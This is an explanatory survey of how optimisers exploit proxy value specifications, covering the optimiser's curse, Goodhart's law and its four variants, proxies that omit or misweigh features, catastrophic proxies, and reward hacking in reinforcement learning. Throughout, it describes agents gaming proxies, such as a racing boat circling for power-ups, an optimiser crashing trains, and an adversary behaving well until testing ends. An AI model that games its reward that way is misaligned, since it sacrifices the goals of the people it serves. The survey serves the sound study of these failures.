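# Whether optimisers can exploit the value specifications proposed for AI

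## Proxy utility functions and how optimisation exploits them

A value specification defines what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should aim for. It may be a formula written by a programmer, a model trained on people's judgements, a target to hit or a rule for making decisions. Every specification that anyone knows how to produce only approximates what people value. AI safety researchers have therefore long worried that a system that searches hard enough for high-scoring options may choose ones that score well because the approximation is wrong. They have proposed many kinds of specification in response. Some try to improve the approximation, while others leave the system uncertain about it, have the system choose partly at random, or stop it from seeking the highest score. Whether any of these works depends on exactly how the approximation fails under search.

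### Utility, proxies and optimisers

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. True utility, V for short, is how good an outcome is by the values that the designers want the specification to capture. Nobody has V in a form a computer could use, partly because people do not fully know what they want. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, lists this difficulty first in its account of how to give an AI system values. Even a person with settled values seldom knows what an option is worth by them, since that depends on everything the option leads to. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions, treats the "true value" of an option as the figure that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce. Real decision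 makers have to rely on more limited analyses, such as a $50,000 consulting study.

So designers use a substitute for V, called a proxy utility function, or proxy, and written U. For example, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, according to *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia with a large section on AI alignment. The company wanted useful software, and the line count was the proxy.

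An optimiser is any process that searches for options scoring high on a given function. In the simplest model, as Demski and Garrabrant describe it, the optimiser takes a function from actions to scores and returns the highest-scoring action. Gradient ascent, a training method that repeatedly makes small adjustments in whichever direction raises the score, also selects from an enormous space of possible results, though it doesn't check them one at a time. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search favours high-scoring options over the ones that would have come up anyway. Exploitation means raising the proxy score in ways that lower true utility or fail to improve it.

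### Why the top scorer carries a large error

Write the proxy score of an option x as

U(x) = V(x) + E(x),

where E(x) is the error, positive when the proxy rates the option too highly. This assumes nothing, since E is just the difference between the two. An option can come out on top because it is good or because its error is large, and the usual winner has some of each. How much of each depends on the spread. If V and E vary independently from option to option, each along a bell curve centred on zero and equally wide, then on average half of any option's score is error. If the errors spread only a third as widely as the true utilities, the share falls to a tenth.

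The effect is easiest to see when the options do not differ in true utility at all. Take n options, all equally good, and give each an independent error from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one). Each score is fair taken alone, as likely to be too high as too low. The optimiser, though, takes the highest of n scores, and the highest of many fair scores is nearly always too high:

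| Number of options | Winner's expected overestimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

Smith and Winkler give the values for up to ten options. The values for more options come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which puts the expected maximum of n such draws at roughly (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations, so with well-behaved errors like these, a much larger search does not produce a much larger mistake.

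Smith and Winkler named the effect the optimiser's curse, and it does not require normally distributed errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof. The winner is the option with the highest score, and the best option is the one with the highest true utility. The winner's overestimate is its score minus its true utility. The best option's score is no higher than the winner's, and its true utility is no lower, so the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the best option's score minus its true utility. That difference is the best option's own error, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The winner's average overestimate is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever errors sometimes change which option wins.

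The expected disappointment is largest when the options' true values are equal. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, with errors of standard deviation one. A simulation error made the disappointment in their original figures shrink too quickly as Δ grew, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected values in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. At Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed, even though the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time. It falls to 0.07 only at Δ = 3. Errors shared between options also reduce the disappointment. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a bad guess moves all the scores together and has less influence on which plan is chosen.

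### When disappointment becomes harm

None of this yet shows that optimising a proxy makes anything worse. In the example of equal options, the winner is as good as every other option, so the decision maker overestimates it but loses nothing by choosing it. This is the mildest form of exploitation, a higher score with no change in true utility. In the bell-curve case, half the score is error and half is real, so an option scoring 10 has an expected true utility of 5 and an option scoring 20 has an expected true utility of 10. Picking the top scorer is therefore still the best policy available. The Arbital entry, which credits the observation to Garrabrant, concedes that when two normal variables are positively correlated, maximising the visible one is the right way to get a lot of the hidden one.

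Optimising a proxy causes harm only when the proxy greatly overestimates bad options. This can happen when its estimates are noisier for some options than for others. In an example from the Arbital entry, five actions each have a true utility of 10, and their estimates are typically off by 2. Five other actions each have a true utility of −20, and their estimates are typically off by 100. Every estimate is unbiased, yet one of the bad actions gets the highest score about nine times in ten, because errors that large usually give at least one of the five a high estimate. Smith and Winkler's remedy, a Bayesian correction that marks down uncertain estimates, works in this case if someone knows which estimates are noisy.

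Even without noise, optimising a proxy can cause harm if the proxy is systematically wrong and the search moves towards the options where it is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which an analyst chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1 using a model fitted to past data. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the past treatments were randomly assigned, and the analyst uses separate samples for fitting and checking. The model's top-ranked treatment has a predicted outcome comparable to the best achievable outcome, but its real outcome is zero. This is possible because the model is accurate on average over past treatments, and the treatment selected by optimisation is not typical of them. Most tests of a proxy measure its average accuracy, so they provide only weak evidence about the one option that an optimiser will select.

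The shape of the error distribution also matters, because occasional huge errors can outweigh true utility in a way that bell-curve errors cannot. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a "weak" regime, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a "strong" one, in which it lowers the expected value of the true goal.

### Goodhart's law and Goodhart's curse

The general observation is older than the worry about AI. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the familiar generalisation that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The paper applies this to AI benchmarks, where scores increasingly reflect tuning once developers tune their models to the test.

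Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, combined Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. Suppose an AI system has a utility function U that its designers hoped would match their intended function, V. Even if U is an unbiased estimate of V for each option, a search for very high U will tend to find options where U exceeds V by a wide margin, because such options are over-represented among the highest scorers. This can happen without the system resenting its instructions or deliberately looking for loopholes. The problem should also grow with capability, because a stronger search covers more options and so finds rarer and smaller flaws in U.

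The standard illustration is a system trained to maximise smiles as a stand-in for happiness. The highest possible count of smiles comes from covering everything in microscopic smiley faces, which contain no happiness. A world that maximised real human happiness would contain more smiles than the present one, but only a tiny fraction of the number physically possible. Happiness and smiles correlate well across ordinary human lives, so data from those lives would not reveal that maximising smiles leads to microscopic faces.

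The argument is incomplete as a theorem, and the Arbital entry acknowledges that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly. It depends on whether the outcome that maximises U has low V. For a proxy as crude as a smile count, that seems close to certain, because the outcomes people value form a small and intricate set, while the outcomes full of smile-shaped objects form a vast one. For a proxy trained on millions of human judgements, the argument gives only a reason for suspicion, and the question becomes partly empirical. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the designers supplied an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are kept low enough, a proxy built from very little information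 can still improve on the status quo. Both results fit Yudkowsky's view that a proxy good enough for a weak optimiser may be nowhere near good enough for a strong one.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

"Goodhart's law" covers several different failures, and a fix for one may not work for the others. In 2017 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant divided them into four types in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each type and defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

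Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the optimiser's curse. Selecting for the proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal. Height helps in basketball, but a team chosen on height alone will play worse than the general trend suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism unavoidable for any inexact measure. One critic replies in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that it is not Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because with bell-curve errors each extra point of score adds the same fraction of a point of true utility, however high the score.

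In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An instrument that measures wind speed well in ordinary weather may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its highest readings no longer track wind damage as its lower ones did. Such a failure can follow a run of success. Suppose that U and V are positively correlated across the available options, and that physical limits confine all the options to a disc of radius R centred on zero. An optimiser that samples a few options and takes the one with the highest U gets a good V as well. As the sample grows, its choice moves towards the point on the rim where U equals R, and V there is zero, no better than a random pick.

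Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, carrying an umbrella does not make it rain, even though umbrellas and rain are correlated. Similarly, a teacher who alters students' grades can raise them without improving learning.

The adversarial kind needs a second party with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an AI system can face this problem even when it works alone, because a large enough search space is bound to include some options that carry out adversarial strategies, such as a plan that involves building another agent.

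They add that the mechanisms appear roughly in sequence as optimisation grows stronger, first regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. If that is right, it makes testing harder, because an extremal failure may show no sign under weak optimisation and an adversary has reason to behave well until the test is over. Engineers who see a proxy work under weak optimisation have mostly learned about regressional error, the least dangerous kind.

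### Four questions for any value specification

Judging whether an optimiser can exploit a specification requires identifying the proxy. A hand-written objective is an explicit proxy. In a system that learns what people want, the learning rule is also a proxy, and an optimiser can exploit a mistake in that rule just as it can exploit a mistake in a formula.

Whether an optimiser can exploit a proxy also depends on the range of options it can reach, how hard it searches through them, and whether it can act on the measuring process itself. The microscopic smiley faces matter only if the system could make them, and a grade book is a weak point only for someone who can write in it.

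The loss from IBM's scheme of paying programmers by the line is limited because padding a program takes time, and a manager can read the code and change the scheme. That limit depends on programmers writing at human speed and on the manager being able to tell padding from work.

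## Utility functions that omit or misweigh something people value

A count of lines of code omits most of what makes a program worth having, including whether it works. Any utility function short enough for a person to write down will probably omit something too, because people value more things than they can list, and nobody knows how to measure some of them. An agent with no reason to protect an omitted thing may still leave it alone if the agent gains nothing by destroying it. The omission becomes a problem when the thing takes up money, time or space that the agent could use to raise its score.

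*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this competition for resources that is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

The model describes the world by a list of numerical features, such as how well a particular person is doing or how much beauty there is. True utility V increases with every feature. The proxy U increases with some of them and ignores the rest, which are called the unmentioned features. Each feature has a minimum value. A cost function also rises with every feature and must stay within a fixed budget, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The agent starts from the current state of the world and moves by any route towards the highest proxy score the budget allows.

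If this process settles into a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor in that state. Suppose the agent has reached the highest possible proxy score while some unmentioned feature is still above its floor. The agent could lower that feature slightly without changing the proxy score, which does not depend on it. This would free some resources, because every feature requires some, and the agent could use them to raise a feature that the proxy includes. The score would then go up, so it was not the highest possible.

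The proof assumes almost nothing about true utility. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the model to study when maximising a proxy does harm, and points out that the theorem also covers a proxy that is merely correlated with the goal. Suppose people want x, and the agent maximises y because the two have usually gone together. Because the proxy omits x, and x uses up resources, the agent reduces x to its minimum and the correlation disappears.

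The proof relies much more heavily on the cost function. In the model, any feature can always be lowered without changing the others, so no good is a by-product of another. In reality, goods often come together. A hospital that maximises the number of patients who recover will want competent surgeons even if its objective never mentions competence, because incompetent ones lower the score. It has less reason to want kind surgeons if kindness takes up time they could spend operating. The theorem applies to things like kindness, which compete with the measured goal for resources and contribute little to it.

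Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model by requiring the squares of the four features to sum to no more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens if the proxy contains any other pair of features. The best feasible state has each feature at 5, for a true utility of 20. If no feature can go below zero, maximising the sum of revenue and engagement quality puts each of them at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a true utility of 14.1.

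### Happiness without beauty

Neth works with two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x alone, as it might be if nobody could measure beauty. Neither feature can go below zero, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best state divides the budget evenly, with x and y both at 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64. The proxy is highest where y is zero and 2^x is 19. There x is about 4.25, and so is true utility.

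Suppose that the agent starts at x = 3 and y = 3, and cuts beauty only when it has run out of budget:

| State | x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Budget used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Highest proxy score | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The agent does some good at first because it uses previously unused budget. After that, it increases happiness by reducing beauty, and each further gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty. Over the last two steps, the proxy rises by 6% and true utility falls by 29%.

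An agent that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 finishes in the same place, with no beauty at all. But true utility started at only 4, so the agent has raised it by 0.25. People are better off with the proxy maximiser than without it, even though a different agent could have done far more for them. An argument against maximising proxies therefore needs more than the theorem about unmentioned features. It must also show that a world with those features at their minimum values is a bad one.

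### Conditions under which the minimum is bad

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell fill the gap with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Ignoring the floors, the set of all states that reach a given level of true utility and fit the budget must be compact (closed and bounded), whatever the level. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any one direction either exceeds the budget or lowers true utility below that level.

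The happiness and beauty example meets the condition. Neth gives an example that does not, with a budget of x + y ≤ 5, a true utility of x + 2y and a proxy of y. Giving up a unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under Compactness, maximising any incomplete proxy pushes true utility below any given level if the floor of an unmentioned feature is low enough. Without Compactness, the result fails for some incomplete proxy. In the happiness and beauty example, if beauty can fall to −10 instead of 0, the agent raises happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. True utility drops to −5.68, because the agent gives up ten units of beauty for 0.07 of a unit of happiness.

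Neth thinks that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on the floors, which the condition ignores. Compactness holds even when the agent starts at x = 2 and y = 2, where it makes things better. It is too strong because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it. Every feasible state has a utility above any threshold below that limit, and the set of feasible states is unbounded when the floors are ignored. Yet a lower limit need not make the proxy any safer. Replacing x + y in the example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) squeezes true utility between 0 and 1 but preserves the ranking of states, and the agent behaves as before. Compactness now fails, although only the scale of the harm has changed. The second objection seems to me more damaging, since many decision theorists have independent reasons for wanting utility to be bounded.

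Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has some feature the proxy omits above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. The stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and reducing it to the floor would make the world worse than it is now, whatever happened to the other features. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

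Actual Balance gives the right answer for both starting points. The best state without beauty is worth 4.25, less than the 6 at x = 3 and y = 3 but more than the 4 at x = 2 and y = 2. The condition also doesn't require numbers for true utility, because it depends only on how states rank. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Without a formula for good research, the department can still judge whether any quantity of worthless papers would leave its research in a better condition than it is now.

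The condition is nearly circular. Anyone who grants that the agent will push a certain feature to its minimum, and that the world would be worse that way, has already granted the conclusion. But the condition is still useful because it shows that the disagreement depends on how the resulting world compares with the present. Someone content with the present has more to fear from an incomplete objective than someone whose present is nearly unbearable, who might reasonably let the agent run.

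Neth also measures the damage in two ways. The ideal loss is the gap in true utility between the best feasible state and the one where the proxy is highest, about 2.4 in the example. The actual loss compares that final state with the starting point, and is 1.75 from the first start and −0.25 from the second. If the effort of working out true utility and maximising it would reduce utility by less than 2.4, people should do that instead of using the proxy.

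### When the proxy includes everything but gets the weights wrong

Leaving a feature out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so one might expect a small weight to do most of the damage of an omission. In Neth's example it can do all of it. Let the proxy be x + wy, where the correct weight w is 1:

| Weight on beauty | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
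| 1/10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 1/19 or less | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Optimising a proxy that gives beauty half its proper weight loses hardly any value. At a nineteenth of the proper weight, the effect is the same as leaving beauty out of the proxy, because even the unit of beauty that requires giving up the least happiness is no longer worth that loss under the proxy.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result about proxies of this kind, which rise with every feature that people value but may trade the features off at different rates. The frontier of the feasible region consists of the states in which no feature can increase without another decreasing. If the region is bounded, then for any state on the frontier, optimising some such proxy leads to it. The worst outcome of optimising such a proxy is therefore the worst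 state on the frontier. In Neth's example, the worst value is 4.25, at either corner.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its designers have trained it to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Yet some proxies that increase with both quantities are highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and customers have no satisfaction at all. Including every feature still offers some protection, because the agent wastes none of its budget and ends up on the frontier, where it can't increase one quantity without reducing the other. The amount of protection depends on how bad the outcomes are at the ends of the frontier.

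A small model of household shopping gives a formula for the loss. An agent divides a budget among several goods, and the household's true utility is the sum of cⱼ ln fⱼ, where fⱼ is the share of the budget that goes to good j and cⱼ is how much the household values it. The logarithm gives each good diminishing returns and makes it infinitely bad to buy none of something the household values. The best policy is to spend on each good in proportion to its weight. Write pⱼ for the true weight as a share of the total C, and qⱼ for the share that the agent believes in. The agent spends according to q, and the household loses

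C × Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

The sum is the KL divergence between the two sets of shares, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two goods that the household values equally, with C equal to 1, the loss is 0.02 if the agent weights them 60:40, 0.51 at 90:10 and 1.61 at 99:1. The loss grows without limit as the second good's share approaches zero, so omitting a good harms this household more than any finite error in the weights. In Neth's example, by contrast, the loss stops growing once beauty is gone.

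Any wrong weight leaves the household worse off than perfect knowledge would, but choosing the top-ranked policy may still be the best the agent can do, as it is with bell-curve errors. Simulations of the shopping model test this by drawing true weights at random, multiplying each by a random error, and ranking 1,000 ways of spending the budget by the mistaken weights. The error level is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the multiplier. At level 1, where an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a weight by about 2.7, average true utility rises with a policy's rank all the way to the top, so there is no Goodhart effect and the agent should take the top-ranked policy. At level 3, where that factor is about 20, average true utility rises over roughly the 950 lowest-ranked policies and drops sharply over the top 50. An agent would then do better on average by always taking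 the policy at the 95th percentile than by always taking the top one.

The drop is larger when there are few goods and when the household values them about equally. It should disappear if the agent applies a Bayesian correction like Smith and Winkler's, but it could come back if the agent is mistaken about the size of the errors.

A much smaller misjudgement can be serious when an agent acts over a long period, because the agent can collect the same undeserved reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a final goal worth a large reward M and a second state that is valuable only as a means of reaching that goal. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward is correct except that it gives M/20 for being in the second state, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay in that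 state forever, because M/20 at every step averages more than M once in a very long while.

### How small an error can be catastrophic

The errors so far have been missing features or wrong weights. Cross and colleagues also ask what happens if designers can only check how often a proxy disagrees with true utility. They call a proxy catastrophic if expected true utility falls to its lowest possible level as optimisation pressure grows without limit. This must hold for every starting distribution and every optimiser that concentrates on high-scoring states.

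In a world with finitely many states, suppose that true utility runs from 0 to 1 and that people rate no state as a perfect 1. One wrong score is then enough for catastrophe. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
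| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three out of four states, but an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. A test that rules out every catastrophic proxy has to rule out every proxy with even one error. With ten switches, a proxy must be right about 1,024 settings, and each additional switch doubles that number.

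The result is less severe if people regard some states as perfect. To be catastrophic, a proxy then has to score all of those states below the maximum and give the maximum to a terrible state. The more states people regard as perfect, the more the proxy has to get wrong. If they regard half of all states as perfect, and value the others at two or more different levels, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about more than half of all states.

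In a continuous world, no test of this type is strict enough to rule out every catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues let the designers require that the proxy be within some tolerance of true utility at nearly every state, with exceptions as rare as the designers like. One catastrophic proxy that still passes is true utility plus an extremely narrow spike at the worst state, high enough to make that state the best according to the proxy. A designer who samples states at random will almost never land on the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

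If the proxy and true utility could both change only gradually from one state to the next, a spike in the gap between them that was tall enough to matter would also have some width, and a strict enough test would detect it. Gradual change gives less protection in a world with many degrees of freedom, because a wide spike can still occupy a tiny fraction of the possible states. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.1 fills less than a billionth of the volume.

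Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist. They describe the one in their proof as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned with people. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophic one would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model lacks. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, and a spike at the worst possible state would be unusual in a simple function. Cross and colleagues still recommend looking at designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers.

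*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* comes closer to a claim about likelihood, because its model treats both people's values and the agent's environment as random and calculates averages over both. Its lower bound on the bits of information that designers must supply is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The second is one divided by the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. This second factor is needed because some safe outcomes may be impossible, so the designers have to list enough of them to include one that the agent can reach. For a coding agent, the paper suggests that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

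The bound depends heavily on those inputs. The first factor compares a safety threshold with a second number, slightly above the value that an agent would produce by maximising an arbitrary objective unrelated to what people want. If the threshold is 0.5, the second number is 0.001 and no particular outcome has more than a one in a billion chance of being reachable, the bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a phone can store. The bound becomes prohibitive only if arbitrary objectives produce value far closer to zero, or if particular outcomes are far harder to reach. It is also only a minimum, so a proxy that meets it could still be unsafe.

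The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. But human values are related across outcomes, so someone who has learned that people dislike famine in one possible future can be fairly sure that they dislike it in another. A second theorem in the paper allows groups of outcomes to share a value. The bound keeps the same form but can be smaller, because a whole group is easier to reach than a single member. The paper argues that the bound would stay large, but only by assuming that if one outcome in a group is out of reach, all the similar ones are too. That seems doubtful for large groups, since a person who cannot reach one particular future without famine may have many others available. The result therefore implies that catastrophe is likely for an agent that cannot generalise about what people value, but it leaves open how much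 generalisation would help.

### Changing the proxy and stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The simpler one is to forbid the agent to change any feature that the proxy omits. If beauty must stay constant, happiness can rise only as far as the budget allows, and every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But the agent can follow this rule only if it knows what the omitted features are, and the problem arose because the designers couldn't list them. Researchers have tried to avoid needing a list by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

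Their other suggestion is to keep changing the proxy. This doesn't restrain the worst agent the model permits, which might destroy a huge amount of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The only way to guarantee against loss from such an agent is to switch it off at once. So they assume an efficient agent, which takes from omitted features only what it can use. They define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility gained by spending a little more of the budget on it. If the proxy consists of the features with the highest sensitivities, an efficient agent improves true utility for at least a short time, after which people need to pick the features again.

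At the third row of the happiness and beauty table, where x is 4 and y is 2, spending the budget on beauty yields four times as much true utility as spending it on happiness, so beauty should become the proxy at that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining both suggestions, so that the proxy always contains the most sensitive and the least sensitive feature while all other features stay fixed, leads to the best feasible state.

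Neth objects that anyone who could carry this out would hardly need a proxy, because it requires measuring every feature, at least in principle, and knowing how much true utility each one contributes in each state. People use proxies because they cannot do those things. Requiring good results on several proxies at once may help, but if nobody can measure beauty, none of the proxies will include it.

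A less demanding remedy, which Neth calls chill optimisation, requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse. They let the agent maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when true utility starts to fall, and try to write a better proxy before starting again. Researchers have proposed a similar rule, early stopping, for reinforcement learning. Chill optimisation assumes that the agent will let itself be switched off. It does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since true utility may fall from the first step. But it would work very well in the happiness and beauty example, where stopping the agent when the budget ran out would give a true utility of 6.58, against a possible 6.64.

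This remedy depends on people noticing when to stop the agent. If they react only when happiness has reached 4, they have lost everything they gained, and by 4.17 they are well below where they started. They cannot detect the loss from the proxy, which rises throughout. Neth adds that harm may appear long after the optimisation that caused it, and that true utility can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, leading people to stop an agent that was helping. Neth still finds the remedy plausible for public policy, where a government can drop a target once the results look bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for a changing proxy similarly holds only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react.

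## Hand-written reward functions for sequential tasks

The proxies discussed so far score states of the world, such as a way of dividing a budget between happiness and beauty. But an agent that drives a car or writes software acts many times before anyone can judge the result, so its designers usually score each step. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents this way, uses a reward function to assign a number to each action in each situation, and adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as it can. A hand-written reward function is also a proxy, and researchers call exploiting it reward hacking. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled, collecting power-ups, instead of following the track.

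### Returns and visit counts

The standard model of a sequential task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects on average, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so distant rewards count for less. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead matter. It is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

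A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted in the same way. If R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the visit count, then

return = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. A return therefore works like a shopping bill, with rewards as the prices and visit counts as the quantities. The proxy and the true reward function are two price lists for the same baskets of goods.

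### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if one policy has a higher return than another under the proxy but a lower return under the true reward function. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. A proxy is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does (an equivalent proxy) or gives every policy the same return (a trivial proxy).

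Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms:

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Pair of policies in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

A designer can safely leave the kitchen out of the proxy, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom. Roughly, omissions are harmless here as long as they are not together worth more than any single thing the proxy includes.

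Even this limited safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose again that every room is worth 1 and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, has a true return of 1.5 and a proxy return of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a return of 1 under both. The first robot therefore has the higher true return but the lower proxy return.

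Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every task of this kind. If a set of policies contains an open set, every unhackable proxy on it is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. A set of policies is open if slightly changing the action probabilities of any policy in it always gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, namely the policies that give every action a nonzero probability.

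The proof relies on returns being linear in visit counts. If two reward functions differ by more than a change of scale, and neither gives every policy the same return, some small change in visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. An open set contains policies that differ by exactly that change, so the two functions rank those policies in opposite orders. A reversal is avoided only if both functions rank every small change the same way, or if no small change affects the return under one of them. Because returns are linear, the same is then true of large changes. Unlike the theorem about omitted features, this argument does not assume competition for resources.

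The result still holds when only good policies are considered, because the policies whose return is within some margin of the best contain an open set, however small the margin. So do the policies that are nearly deterministic. The result is also a problem for anyone who hopes to write a reward function for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, and leave out people's broader values. Unless the narrow function is trivial or ranks every policy as those values do, some policy will be better than another at the task but worse by those values.

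### When the agent has finitely many policies

Useful unhackable proxies exist for some finite sets of policies, including the deterministic policies of many finite tasks. One way to find such a proxy is to rotate the true reward function gradually towards its exact opposite. Every strict preference between two policies must reverse on the way, and each passes through a tie before it reverses. The reward function at the first tie is the proxy. It ranks two policies as equal although one is better, but it puts no pair in the wrong order.

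This works only if the first tie leaves out at least one policy, because a proxy that ties all the policies is trivial. Skalse and colleagues' original theorem lacked a condition to ensure this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and a proxy for two policies is equivalent if it puts them in the right order, hackable if it reverses them and trivial if it ties them. With three policies whose visit counts are not on one line, the rotation can avoid tying all three.

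There may still be little room to simplify a reward function. Skalse and colleagues analyse a task with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies. For each of the 12, a simpler proxy can rank two of the policies equally, but any proxy that ranks three equally must rank all four equally.

### Reversals that training may never reach

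Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem shows that there is a pair of policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, but training may never produce either one. Some reversals are also harmless. An agent learning to wash dishes could in principle find a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, giving it a low proxy return and a high true return. Training is very unlikely to find that policy. A simple policy with a high true return and a modest proxy return is more worrying. Training may find it early, leading people to trust the proxy, and then move on to policies with higher proxy returns but lower true returns.

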